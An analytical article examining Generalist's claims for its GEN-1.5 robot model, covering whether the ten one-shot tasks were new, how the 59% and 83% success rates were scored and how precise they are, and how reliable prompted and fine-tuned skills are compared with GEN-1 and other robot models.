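
A further test could combine the methods by giving the fine-tuned model a demonstration in its context window. Akyürek and colleagues kept the examples in the prompt after training on them. In a separate test on visual puzzles, their model solved 11 fewer puzzles out of 80 when they trained it on each example alone instead of alongside the others. Generalist hasn't said whether its training sequences contained more than one demonstration. If they did, the ten steps may also have helped train GEN-1.5 to learn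 from its context.

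## The ten tasks and whether they were new to the model

Фокин (2026), in *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*, an article for the Russian science site N + 1, describes the test robot as a stationary two-armed machine that handled objects on a tabletop. The text of Generalist's announcement mentions only some of the ten tasks, such as opening jars and handling zips, but IoT Tech News lists them all. The table adds the main physical demand of each task.

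| Task | Main physical demand |
|---|---|
| Retrieving money from a purse | Reaching into a soft container and pinching a thin, flexible note |
| Twisting the lid off a glass jar | Turning the lid without letting the jar turn with it |
| Folding paper | Lifting one edge of a sheet and bending it over without crumpling it |
| Stacking two cups | Lining up one cup with the other before letting go |
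| Sweeping trash with a brush | Keeping the bristles on the table while pushing loose pieces |
| Opening a book cover | Getting under a thin edge and swinging it over |
| Brushing a cube into a bowl | Steering one object to a target with a tool |
| Turning a phone upside down | Lifting a flat, smooth object and rotating it without dropping it |
| Unzipping a pencil pouch | Pinching a small tab and pulling it while the pouch stays in place |
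| Removing a vacuum pad | Pulling the pad off without dragging the machine along |

The caption of Generalist's results chart gives the two averages but no scores for individual tasks, and neither IoT Tech News nor Фокин reports any. These sources therefore don't show whether folding paper was harder for the robot than stacking cups, or which tasks improved most after the ten gradient steps.

### What the set covers

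In all ten tasks, the robot has to press, pinch, pull or twist with roughly the right force. Several involve thin or flexible objects, such as banknotes, paper and fabric, which can bend or slip when the gripper touches them. In the two brushing tasks, the robot has to control the far end of a tool. A second hand is useful for some of the others, for example to hold the pouch while the first pulls the zip.

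Every task is short, unlike a long sequence such as clearing a table and loading a dishwasher. None involves heavy loads, liquids or parts that must fit together precisely. The robot stays in place, so it never has to navigate an unfamiliar room. Li says it is still unknown whether physical prompting works for complex flexible objects, long tasks or completely unfamiliar scenes.

Generalist doesn't explain how it chose the ten tasks. The announcement illustrates one-shot learning with a task that isn't one of them, putting a marker into a cup. Picking ten tasks from a larger group after prompting had worked well on them would give a higher average success rate than fixing the ten in advance.

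The ten tasks are also somewhat less varied than their number suggests, since two of them consist of pushing things with a brush. Removing a vacuum pad resembles servicing robot vacuums, which Generalist had already taught GEN-1, though Generalist doesn't say whether that servicing included taking off a pad. GEN-1 serviced the vacuums more than 200 times in a row. Its success rate was 99%, compared with 50% for GEN-0 and 2% for a version of GEN-0 with no pretraining.

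GEN-1 had also learned to fold boxes and T-shirts and to pack phones. GEN-1.5 may have learned from those recordings too, if its pretraining included robot data.

### What "new" can mean

Li calls the ten "new tasks", and Generalist says the model can learn a new task in seconds. Neither defines "new", which could mean at least three things here:

| Meaning of "new" | What it would mean for the jar task | Does it apply to the ten tasks? |
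|---|---|---|
| Never seen in pretraining | No pretraining recording shows anyone twisting the lid off a jar | Generalist doesn't claim this |
| Not deliberately included | Nobody added recordings of jars to prepare the model for the test | Generalist claims this |
| Not used for adaptation | The model took no gradient steps on jar demonstrations before the attempt | Yes for the 59% result, no for the 83% result |

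Generalist says the tasks "were not engineered into the pretraining data beforehand". That rules out practice sessions recorded for the test, but the data could still include thousands of times when people happened to open a jar while wearing the recording devices.

The model had probably seen the more common tasks before. Generalist said the GEN-0 dataset would include "every manipulation task humans can think of", from peeling potatoes to threading bolts, and by GEN-1 the dataset had grown to half a million hours. If people opened a screw-top container once every 100 hours and removed a vacuum pad once every 100,000 hours, it would contain 5,000 examples of the first task and five of the second. The 59% average could therefore combine tasks that were very familiar to the model with tasks it had rarely seen.

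Generalist also calls the tasks in its weight-change and single-step experiments "held-out". A team can keep its own recordings of a task out of pretraining while other people's recordings of the same activity stay in. For the GEN-0 experiments, Generalist made sure that the pretraining and fine-tuning data didn't overlap and came from different people in different environments, so the fine-tuning recordings were new to the model, but the activities in them may have been familiar.

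Researchers with smaller datasets can be much more exact about what is new to a model. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to move bowls between locations and kept ten combinations of starting place and destination out of training. They also counted the related tasks that remained in the training data. For example, the robot had never trained on moving a bowl from beside the plate to the stove, but it had trained on nine tasks with the same starting place and nine with the same destination.

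### The search of 1,891,392 scenes

Generalist did publish one search of its pretraining data, for a robot it had fine-tuned on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. When the team gave the robot a dustpan instead of a brush, it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched 1,891,392 scenes for similar activities and found that even the closest ones were not much like the task. As far as the company knows, nobody in the pretraining data used a dustpan this way.

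The fine-tuning task appears to be one of the ten, brushing a cube into a bowl. The search is therefore some evidence that this task was unusual in the data, but Generalist doesn't report a similar search for the other nine.

The search also relied on text descriptions, so its results depended on how well those descriptions matched what people did. In Generalist's search tool for GEN-0, each recording has a text label, and software places labels with similar meanings close together on a map. A user types a description and sees videos from the nearest region. If the GEN-1.5 search worked the same way, it would find a scene labelled "tipping crumbs out of a dustpan" but could miss the same movement in a scene labelled "cleaning the kitchen".

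Longer scenes make such misses more likely. If the 1,891,392 scenes covered as many hours as GEN-1's dataset, they would last about 16 minutes each, enough time for dozens of actions that a short label leaves out. If they were much shorter, the search would have covered only part of a dataset that size. Generalist doesn't report how long the scenes are or how much of its data it searched.

### How far the tasks are from pretraining

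According to Li, Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who thinks repetition in the training data is important, is cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5. But Fan warns that whether one demonstration is enough depends on how much the task differs from the pretraining data. Li adds that if the model had already seen things very similar to the zips, jars and wallets in the test, succeeding after one demonstration is different from learning an unfamiliar task.

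Skild AI quotes Fan making a similar argument about picking up an object the robot has never seen. Fan says that with enough pretraining data, the robot can do this without fine-tuning, because the model "just knows" what to do when it has trained on similar scenes.

A demonstration of a familiar task only has to indicate which of the model's existing skills to use, while a demonstration of an unfamiliar task also has to show how to do it. Generalist's remark that the model "nearly knows" what the demonstration shows suggests that the ten tasks were closer to familiar than unfamiliar. Learning such tasks from a demonstration would still be useful in a kitchen, where most jobs are familiar, but less useful in a factory with a custom-built machine that appears in none of the recordings.

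Experiments by Patel and colleagues support Fan's argument. They compared robots given a demonstration with robots given an instruction in words. On the original tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, which both groups had trained on, average success was 97.5% with a demonstration and 96.2% with words. On unseen two-step tasks, such as opening a drawer and then putting a wine bottle on top of the cabinet, the robots given a demonstration did better by 10.7%.

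The researchers then removed the training examples in which the robot practised only the second step, with the first already done. This made the test tasks less like anything the robot had practised, and the advantage of demonstrations rose to 20.8%.

Skild reports a larger contrast. On unseen tasks, S1 reached 66% from one demonstration, while a version trained on the same 100,000 hours of data but given instructions in words reached 9%. On familiar tasks, the demonstration brought only a moderate gain, and with 1,000 hours of training data it led to a lower score than instructions in words, 43% against 53%.

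Skild also says that the tasks in rival work, including Generalist's, are mostly either short or already in the pretraining data. The ten tasks are short, but Skild gives no evidence about what the GEN-1.5 data contains.

Testing the model on an object built after the recordings were made would settle the question for at least one task. The object could be a latch that opens only after a push, a quarter turn and a second push. The recordings would include pushing and turning, but not this sequence on this object. Teaching a new kind of movement from one demonstration would be even harder. Patel and colleagues leave that for future work, because their unseen manipulation tasks recombined movements the robot had already learned.

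### Separating the demonstration from the scene

A closed pencil pouch on an otherwise empty table suggests unzipping, and a brush beside trash suggests sweeping. Patel and colleagues point out that in existing simulated benchmarks the scene often reveals the task, which makes the prompt unnecessary. If, for example, GEN-1.5 could complete the ten tasks 40% of the time with no demonstration in its context window, the demonstrations would account for only 19 of the 59 percentage points.

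Some of Generalist's other examples make this more plausible. Models fine-tuned only to put a single block into a bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour, and one removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl. Neither the extra blocks nor the paper had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model might do something similar with a pouch, although it would lack even that small amount of task training.

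One control is to repeat the test without a prompt, using the same objects in the same starting positions, but the result could mislead because GEN-1.5 learned to continue whatever activity appears in its window. If the window shows only motionless arms, the model may keep them still. Success would then be close to zero, and a demonstration of almost anything might raise it by getting the robot to move.

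A second control, with the wrong prompt, deals with this problem. The operator inserts a demonstration of a different task, so the window still shows grippers handling objects but gives the wrong information about what to do. A half-open zip would suit this test well because the robot could move it either way. Suppose that, left to itself, the model tends to open zips:

| Demonstration in the window | Result if the robot follows the scene | Result if the robot follows the demonstration |
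|---|---|---|
| Opening the zip | Opens it | Opens it |
| Closing the zip | Opens it | Closes it |
| None | Opens it | No demonstration to follow |

Only the middle row distinguishes between the two explanations. In practice, the robot would probably close the zip in some attempts and open it in others, and the proportions would show how strongly the demonstration influenced the robot's behavior.

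Patel and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a real robot and a sweater. They trained the robot on three folds that all started from the same unfolded sweater, so the scene alone didn't show which fold to make. The robot succeeded in 59 of 75 attempts when given demonstrations and in 74 when given instructions in words. In 12 of the 16 failures with demonstrations, it made the wrong fold or switched to a different one partway through. It often carried out the wrong fold competently, so the difficulty was in identifying which task the demonstration showed.

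Many of these mistakes might never have appeared if each sweater had started in a position that suited only one fold. The researchers attribute the confusion to training on only three tasks. GEN-1.5 had far broader training and may be much better at identifying the task.

Generalist has published no results from either control. The closest evidence is the live recording with the pencil pouch, in which the robot changes its behavior when the operator swaps the demonstration. But the pouch is also open by then, which might be enough to prompt the robot to reach inside.

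Both controls would be easy to run, since they need no training and use the same robot and objects, though they would triple the length of the one-shot test if each condition had the same number of attempts. GEN-1.5 also accepts language, so Generalist could add a condition in which the operator only types "unzip the pouch". Skild argues that words are usually enough for a single simple action, and all ten tasks have names of a few words. If typed instructions also produced about 59% success, the demonstrations would be giving the model little more information than the task's name does.

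## How success was scored and how precise the averages are

Generalist's announcement reports success rates of 59% and 83% without defining success. Its text and captions don't specify how many times the robot attempted each task, how long it had, or whether a half-finished task earned any credit. They also don't specify who judged the attempts, or whether the judges knew which condition they were watching. The only detail about starting positions is that a prompted model must improvise "under new initial conditions". The objects presumably moved between the demonstration and the attempt, but Generalist doesn't say how far.

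Such gaps are common in robotics. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands with fingers, and only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate. Ninety-eight of the 113 defined success, and no two definitions were the same.

Pavani's press article, *New Robot Learns Physical Skills From Brief Demonstrations*, wrongly gives the average with one demonstration as 94%, a figure that does not appear in Generalist's announcement.

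### How the criterion changes the score

Suppose the robot tries to open the glass jar ten times, with these results:

| What happens | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The lid comes off within 30 seconds and the jar stays upright | 5 |
| The lid comes off within 30 seconds, but the jar tips over | 2 |
| The lid comes off after 50 seconds, and the jar stays upright | 1 |
| The robot loosens the lid but doesn't remove it | 1 |
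| The robot never gets hold of the lid | 1 |

The score depends on what the judge counts:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Lid off within 30 seconds, jar upright | 50% |
| Lid off within 30 seconds | 70% |
| Lid off, no time limit | 80% |
| One third of a point each for gripping, loosening and removing the lid | 87% |

The robot did the same things in every row, yet the highest and lowest scores are 37 points apart, which is more than the 24 points between Generalist's two averages.

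Scoring both conditions by the same criterion would make the comparison fairer, but the size of the gap would still depend on the criterion. If most failures with one demonstration were near misses, such as a loosened lid, partial credit would raise the 59% a lot and the 83% only a little.

People watching the same attempt can disagree about whether it succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three members of the research team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and knocked it over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends writing a detailed criterion before the test begins and having someone other than the criterion's author judge the attempts, because a second person is more likely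 to notice what it leaves unclear.

Time limits can matter just as much. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute tested robots on turning a mug upright in simulation and in reality. The real robots did better, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time, while a person decided when to stop the real attempts. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real attempts, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level.

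Partial credit raised scores substantially in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a set of 120 simulated tasks developed at Nvidia. The π0.5 robot model completed 28.0% of its attempts, but scored 43% on the same attempts when each completed part of a task earned credit. Another model, GR00T N1.6, completed 7.2% and scored 17% with partial credit. Partial credit multiplied π0.5's score by about 1.5 and GR00T N1.6's by more than 2, so one kind of score cannot be converted into the other at a fixed rate.

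Success rates also depend on how hard the testers choose to make the tasks. The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, and warns that absolute rates are easy to shift, for example by varying the starting positions more. A task is easier if the jar always stands within a few centimetres of its place in the demonstration than if it may stand anywhere on the table.

### What the ± figures measure

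The ±10% and ±9% beside Generalist's two averages are standard deviations. They measure how widely the results are spread around each average, not how uncertain the average is. The standard error measures that uncertainty, and it shrinks as the number of results grows.

The announcement doesn't say which results these standard deviations describe. They could be the success rates of the ten tasks, or the averages from several repeats of the whole test. If they are the ten tasks' success rates, the standard error of each average is:

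standard error = standard deviation / √(number of tasks)

The standard error is 10/√10, or about 3.2 points, for the 59% average and 9/√10, or about 2.8 points, for the 83% average. Treating the two averages as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(3.2² + 2.8²), or about 4.3 points. The 24-point gap is about 5.6 times that, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

The two averages aren't fully independent, because both conditions used the same ten tasks. If the tasks that are hard with a prompt are also hard after fine-tuning, the standard error of the gap is smaller than 4.3 points. In the worst case, where the tasks with the highest success rates with a prompt have the lowest after fine-tuning, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the gap would still be 4 times as large.

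If the spread is across tasks, it also limits how far any one task's success rate can be from the average. In a set of ten numbers with a standard deviation of 10, none can differ from the mean by more than about 30. Each task's success rate would therefore be between roughly 29% and 89% with one demonstration, and at least 56% after ten gradient steps. That would rule out a split as extreme as ContextFlow's between object and spatial tasks.

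### How much of the spread could be chance

Some of the spread between tasks would appear even if all ten were equally hard, for the same reason that ten fair coins tossed twenty times each won't all land heads ten times. The size of this effect follows from the binomial formula:

chance spread = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a task has a true success rate p and is tried n times, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.59 and ten trials, that is √(0.59 × 0.41/10), or about 16 percentage points. Lowering it to 10 points, the figure Generalist reports, would take about 24 trials per task.

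Chance and real differences between tasks combine by adding their squares, so any assumed number of trials implies how much of the 10 points is left for real differences:

| Trials per task | Spread from chance | Spread left for real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | none, since chance alone exceeds 10 |
| 24 | 10 points | almost none |
| 50 | 7 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 9 points |

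With about 24 trials per task, chance alone could produce the whole ±10% spread, so the ten tasks could have been equally hard for GEN-1.5. For the fine-tuned model, which succeeded 83% of the time, chance alone would produce a spread of 9 points with about 17 trials per task.

The spread in scores is too uncertain to show that Generalist ran about 20 trials per task, because it is estimated from only ten tasks. If the scores follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 10 points is compatible with a true one from about 7 to 18. Ten trials per task is also possible. That would usually produce a spread nearer 16 points, but about one in fifteen such tests would produce a spread of 10 or less.

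### Clues to the number of trials

If every task had the same number of trials and each trial was a pass or a fail, the averages imply at least seven trials per task. With seven, 41 successes out of 70 round to 59% and 58 out of 70 round to 83%. No smaller number of trials per task can produce an average that rounds to 59%. With five, for example, 29 successes out of 50 is 58% and 30 is 60%.

Seventy trials per condition would be enough to show that the gap is more than chance. The binomial formula gives standard errors of 5.9 and 4.5 points for the two averages. The gap between them is 24 points, 3.2 times its standard error of 7.4 points. This calculation doesn't use the ± figures, so it holds whether they describe differences between tasks or between repeats of the whole test.

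Smaller differences in success rate take far more trials to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each model. That many trials gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. The same calculation for 59% and 83% gives about 55 trials of each.

Scores for single tasks are much less precise than the averages. Testing whether ten gradient steps help with the jar would take those 55 trials on the jar alone. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true rate 95% of the time, for every possible result from ten trials. For six successes it runs from 31% to 83%, so a score of 60% on the jar would be weak evidence of whether the jar was harder than the other tasks. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100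 trials per task for conclusions about individual tasks.

Generalist also reports 66.5% success after a single gradient step. A pass-or-fail test needs at least 155 trials to produce that percentage, with 103 successes. Generalist may have run that many, but this would be unusual, since *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 trials per condition is typical in its field. Generalist may instead have averaged the results of several training runs, or given partial credit.

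If the ten-task averages also include partial credit, the minimum of seven trials no longer holds. The binomial formula would then give an upper limit on the spread due to chance, because partial-credit scores vary no more than pass-or-fail scores with the same average.

### What the standard errors leave out

A standard error reflects only the variation in the results. The 3.2-point standard error for the one-demonstration average would apply to other tasks only if Generalist had drawn its ten at random from a larger set. If the company picked tasks that had already gone well, more trials of the same tasks would make the average more precise but leave it inflated.

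The choice of demonstration raises the same problem within a single task. If three recordings of someone opening the jar led to 40%, 60% and 80% success, a hundred trials with the third would give a precise score of about 80%, but a user who records one demonstration at home should expect about 60%. Generalist doesn't say whether it used one recording or several for each task, or whether the operator tried different recordings before the test.

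The fine-tuned model has a similar source of luck in its training, because the software picks its batches at random and each training run ends with slightly different weights. The Toyota researchers express this as:

P(success | data) = ∫ P(success | w) P(w | data) dw

Here w is the set of weights that training produces. The formula averages the success rate over all the weights that training on the same data could produce. Testing one trained model many times measures the success rate for only one value of w. The Toyota researchers trained each model once, because repeating the training and testing would have taken a lot of resources. GEN-1.5's ten steps take few resources by comparison, so Generalist could train five versions for each task and divide the trials among them.

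The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, but *Physical AI* points out that they may be linked through a shared setup or operator. If the camera shifts slightly halfway through the jar test, for example, it hurts all the later attempts, and the fifty trials carry less information than fifty independent trials would.

A robot's success rate can change drastically when its surroundings change. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If Generalist tested prompting one week and fine-tuning the next, part of the 24-point difference between them could come from changes in the test conditions.

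Judges could also favour one condition. A judge who expects the fine-tuned model to do better might count a tipped jar as a success for that model but a failure for the prompted one. If that happened in one attempt out of ten, it would add 10 points to the gap, and running more trials wouldn't remove them.

More trials would not separate the effect of the prompt from what the robot could do without one, or the effect of extra data from the effect of weight updates.

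### Blind tests and confidence intervals

The Toyota study guarded against several of these problems. Its evaluators set up one starting arrangement and had every model attempt it, in random order, before moving on to the next. They reset the scene each time by matching the live camera picture to a reference image laid over it. They didn't know which model was running. Each model made 50 real-world attempts per task in each set of conditions.

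They also answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A separate group then rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 attempts and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success results. Mistakes at that rate would move an average by two or three points at most, which is small compared with the 24-point gap between 59% and 83%. The discrepancy rate could be higher without written questions.

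The same method would suit GEN-1.5, because a judge who sees only the tabletop can't tell whether the robot is working from a prompt or from updated weights. A colleague at another screen could load the two versions in random order, with the jar starting in the same place for both.

Generalist used blind judging for GEN-0 and plotted its success rates with standard errors. The GEN-1.5 announcement mentions neither blind judging nor standard errors.

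Confidence intervals would also have been easy to include. Nvidia's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%, and narrowing it to about two points on either side would take 1,030 attempts.

If every task had the same number of pass-or-fail trials, each of Generalist's averages would also require at least seventy attempts. With seventy, the method Nvidia uses would give a range of roughly 46% to 70% for one demonstration and 72% to 91% after ten gradient steps. Each range is about 20 points wide, but they don't overlap.

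The tasks are short enough that more precise averages wouldn't take long to collect. If an attempt takes a minute, including the time to reset the scene, 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks in both conditions would take about 17 hours. A ten-row table could report the number of attempts, the number of successes and the criterion for success for each task.

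## How reliable the learned skills are

Generalist describes the skills GEN-1.5 learns from a prompt as "more brittle than finetuned models", meaning they are more likely to fail when conditions differ slightly from the demonstration. It also says that these skills survive some changes to the scene and that the robot can recover from mistakes. It gives no numbers for these claims, so a user can't tell how far a jar can move before the skill fails. The company also says that the tasks are simple and short and the success rates are modest.

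A brittle skill can have the same average success rate as a robust one. Suppose two robots each open a jar in 59% of attempts. One does equally well wherever the jar stands. The other succeeds 95% of the time when the jar is within a few centimetres of its position in the demonstration and 23% of the time elsewhere, and the testers split the attempts evenly between the two cases. If they had always put the jar near its original position, the brittle robot would have scored 95% and the other 59%.

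### Average success, robustness and long runs

| Property | How to measure it with jars | What Generalist reports for GEN-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | Share of attempts in which the lid comes off | 59% and 83% over ten tasks |
| Robustness | Drop in that share when someone changes the jar, the table or the lighting | Videos and general statements |
| Long runs | Number of jars opened before a person has to step in | Nothing |

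The ten-task test measured average success. The objects probably started in somewhat different places on each attempt, so the averages may also reflect a little robustness, but measuring robustness separately would require scores for each set of conditions.

Generalist makes its broadest claims about robustness for fine-tuned models, which it says worked with new objects, new surroundings and new robot bodies. After ten gradient steps on twisting the lid off a jar, for example, the robot could open cups and bottles it had never seen, though it had to find new places to grip with both hands and turn its wrist differently for each lid. Generalist's claims for prompted skills are narrower: they generalise to "some perturbations" and carry over to different robot hands and to objects of new sizes in new positions.

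Such a difference would make sense, since fifty demonstrations show the model more of what can vary than one does. Generalist could measure it by testing the prompted and fine-tuned models under the same changes, such as a wider jar or a cluttered table, and comparing how many points each one loses.

### Five tasks in a row

Many useful jobs consist of several short tasks, and a failure in any of them can spoil the whole job. If each task has success rate p and failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing k tasks in a row is:

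P(k in a row) = pᵏ

| Success rate per task | Two in a row | Five in a row | Average successes before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 35% | 7% | 1.4 |
| 83% | 69% | 39% | 4.9 |
| 96% | 92% | 82% | 24 |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 99 |

The last column is p/(1 − p). At 59%, someone would have to help the robot after every one or two tasks. Even at 83%, most five-task jobs would include at least one failure. Generalist's video chains two prompts to have the robot open a pouch and take out money. If each step succeeded at the ten-task average of 59%, the whole job would work about a third of the time.

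Failures are unlikely to be fully independent. When a robot does different tasks in sequence, each task starts from the state the last one left. A zip opened just far enough to count as a success may still leave too narrow a gap for the gripper, which would make the chance of finishing the whole job lower than the figures in the table.

A run of successes on the same task can be more likely than the average success rate implies. If half of all jar-opening recordings gave 98% success as prompts and the other half gave 20%, the average would still be 59%. But the chance of opening five jars in a row with one randomly chosen recording would be 45%, because a good recording stays good for all five.

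### When a second attempt helps

A robot that fails can often try again. With one retry, its chance of success becomes:

P(success within two attempts) = p + (1 − p) × p

If attempts are independent, a prompted robot with a 59% success rate would succeed within two attempts 83% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.59). That matches the fine-tuned model's average on its first attempt. With one retry, the fine-tuned model would reach 97%.

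This calculation assumes that the failed attempt leaves the scene unchanged. Suppose the jar holds dried beans. The robot can try again if the gripper slips off the lid, but if it loosens the lid and then knocks the jar over, a second attempt at opening the jar won't recover the spilled beans.

A more realistic formula allows for such failures:

P(success within two attempts) = p + (1 − p) × s × r

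Here s is the share of failures that leave the scene intact, and r is the success rate of a second attempt after such a failure. If half of the failures are spills and the retry works 59% of the time, the total success rate is 71%. If the retry works only 30% of the time, because the jars the robot fails to open the first time tend to have stiff lids, the total falls to 65%.

A bad recording also makes a retry less useful. In the example above, a second attempt with the same recording raises average success from 59% to only 68%, because most failures come from bad recordings, which are still bad the second time. Picking another recording at random before the retry would bring the total back to 83%. After a failure, an operator may therefore do better to switch recordings than to retry with the same one.

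The 59% success rate may already include some retries. GEN-1.5 receives new images as it works and can regrip a lid it has dropped, so a trial that Generalist counted as one attempt could contain several tries at the lid. The remaining failures would then be those the robot couldn't fix itself, so another attempt would help less than the formula suggests. A person or program would also have to notice the failure and order the retry.

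### GEN-1's 99% and its long runs

In April 2026, Generalist reported much higher reliability for GEN-1: 99% success on three tasks, using about one hour of robot data for each. On the same three tasks, GEN-0 averaged 64% after fine-tuning, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19%.

The company also filmed six tasks running without human intervention and counted the repetitions for five of them. The last column below gives the chance of that many successes in a row if each repetition succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent.

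| Task | Charted success rate | Run without intervention | Chance of that run at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | not given | 86 | 42% |
| Packing phones | 99% | over 100 | 37% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | over 200 | 13% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 200 | 13% |
| Packing blocks | not given | over 1,800 | about 1 in 70 million |
| Sorting car parts into kits | not given | over an hour | no count given |

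The robot therefore can't have packed blocks at a 99% success rate with independent failures. It would need a rate of about 99.96% per block to have an even chance of reaching 1,800. But a run without intervention can still include mistakes, since the robot may drop a block, pick it up again and carry on. Long runs so measure recovery as well as success, and may be the more useful measurement for someone who wants to leave a robot alone for an afternoon.

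GEN-1's results took much more preparation than GEN-1.5's. GEN-1's one hour of data is 12 times the five minutes behind GEN-1.5's 83% average, and between 300 and 1,200 times the length of a single prompt. GEN-1's methods also included reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, human guidance, and new techniques for running the finished model. Generalist says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model.

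The tasks were chosen differently too. Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried with GEN-1 reached 99%, so that figure describes the tasks that went well, while the 59% and 83% averages cover all ten tasks, including the worst. Generalist also says some jobs would need a success rate above 99%, or greater speed, before the robot was useful in practice.

### A trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines

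Google DeepMind has since published a success rate from working factories for Gemini Robotics 2.5, a robot model it launched in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable yet for turning images and language into movement. Humanoid robots running the model sorted loose metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A separate model tracked the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

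The 96% came after the robot was trained for the job. Jeff Cardenas, head of the robot's manufacturer, Apptronik, credited a few weeks of further training with large gains and said performance dropped only slightly on the real line, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报 (*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). That training is much closer to GEN-1's hour of robot data than to a demonstration of a few seconds.

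DeepMind's 96% success rate is hard to judge without knowing whether it applies to single brackets or whole sets. The robot had to take brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. If the rate applies to single brackets, a set of ten would be complete and correct 66% of the time. If it applies to whole sets, the robot was far more than 96% accurate with each bracket. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The project is still a proof of concept.

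The same model did much worse on some laboratory tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. So a model can be fairly reliable at a job it has prepared for and still fail about half the time at sweeping.

### Prompting as a first stage of training

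Generalist presents prompting as a quick way to reach a base level of performance that later training can refine "towards mastery". It doesn't describe that training, but the prompted robot could produce the data for it. An operator would show the robot one demonstration, have it attempt the task many times, and fine-tune the model on recordings of the successful attempts.

At a 59% success rate, collecting fifty good recordings would take about 85 attempts. If each success lasts six seconds, matching GEN-1's hour of robot data would take 600 successes and about 1,000 attempts, or 17 hours of work at one attempt a minute. A person steering the robot by remote control would waste fewer attempts but would have to perform every one, while a person working with a prompted robot only has to reset the objects and judge the results.

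Reinforcement learning could also benefit. It makes actions that led to success more likely, so a robot that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. A robot that starts with a 59% success rate would get useful feedback within the first few minutes.

Training a model only on its own successes may preserve its weaknesses. If the prompted robot opens the jar mainly when the jar is close to where it was in the demonstration, most of the recordings will show it there, and the fine-tuned model could still fail when the jar is elsewhere, which the extra training was meant to fix. The operator could counter this by moving the jar around and recording demonstrations by hand for the positions where the robot keeps failing.

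### Improvisation after light fine-tuning

Generalist's announcement includes examples of a robot handling situations that the task data didn't cover. After fine-tuning on recordings of people using a brush, the robot scooped a block into a bowl with a dustpan. It could also sweep the block in with a banana, and it brushed with either hand, although the people in the recordings had used only one.

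The model that removed a sheet of paper from the bowl had taken only one gradient step on the block task, and it sometimes laid the paper back on top afterwards. When a Lego brick got stuck on the fingertips of one gripper, the robot removed it with its other hand.

Generalist says helpful departures from the demonstrations are more frequent and more sophisticated in GEN-1.5 than in GEN-1, and that this behaviour grows stronger with fewer gradient steps. The company suggests that a lightly adapted model stays closer to what it learned in pretraining and so can draw on a broader range of behaviour. But it gives no counts. A lightly trained model might simply follow its demonstrations less closely, which would also produce more unhelpful departures, and a selection of videos can't show the ratio between the two.

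A prompted model has taken no gradient steps, so by Generalist's reasoning it should have the broadest range of behaviour, yet the company calls prompted skills more brittle. Both could be true, because the model may be able to move a block in many ways but have only one example showing which of them suit the task.

When it released GEN-1, Generalist warned that emergent behaviour could also be "at times a liability", because a robot's actions have physical consequences. Its examples of improvisation included shaking a bag to settle an object inside, tidying misplaced items and reaching for things as they fall. Behaviour that is useful in one situation could do harm in another. Shaking a bag could break eggs inside it, and reaching for a falling cup could injure someone whose hands are nearby.

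Generalist concluded that success in robotics depends on the user and includes avoiding what the robot should not do. An ordinary success rate may not reflect this. A judge who checks only whether the block is in the bowl would pass the robot that used a banana, or one that swept the block in with somebody's phone. The same judge might pass a robot that sorted every block on the table by colour when its owner wanted only one block moved. The scoring criterion would have to list forbidden actions as well as the goal to catch such behaviour.

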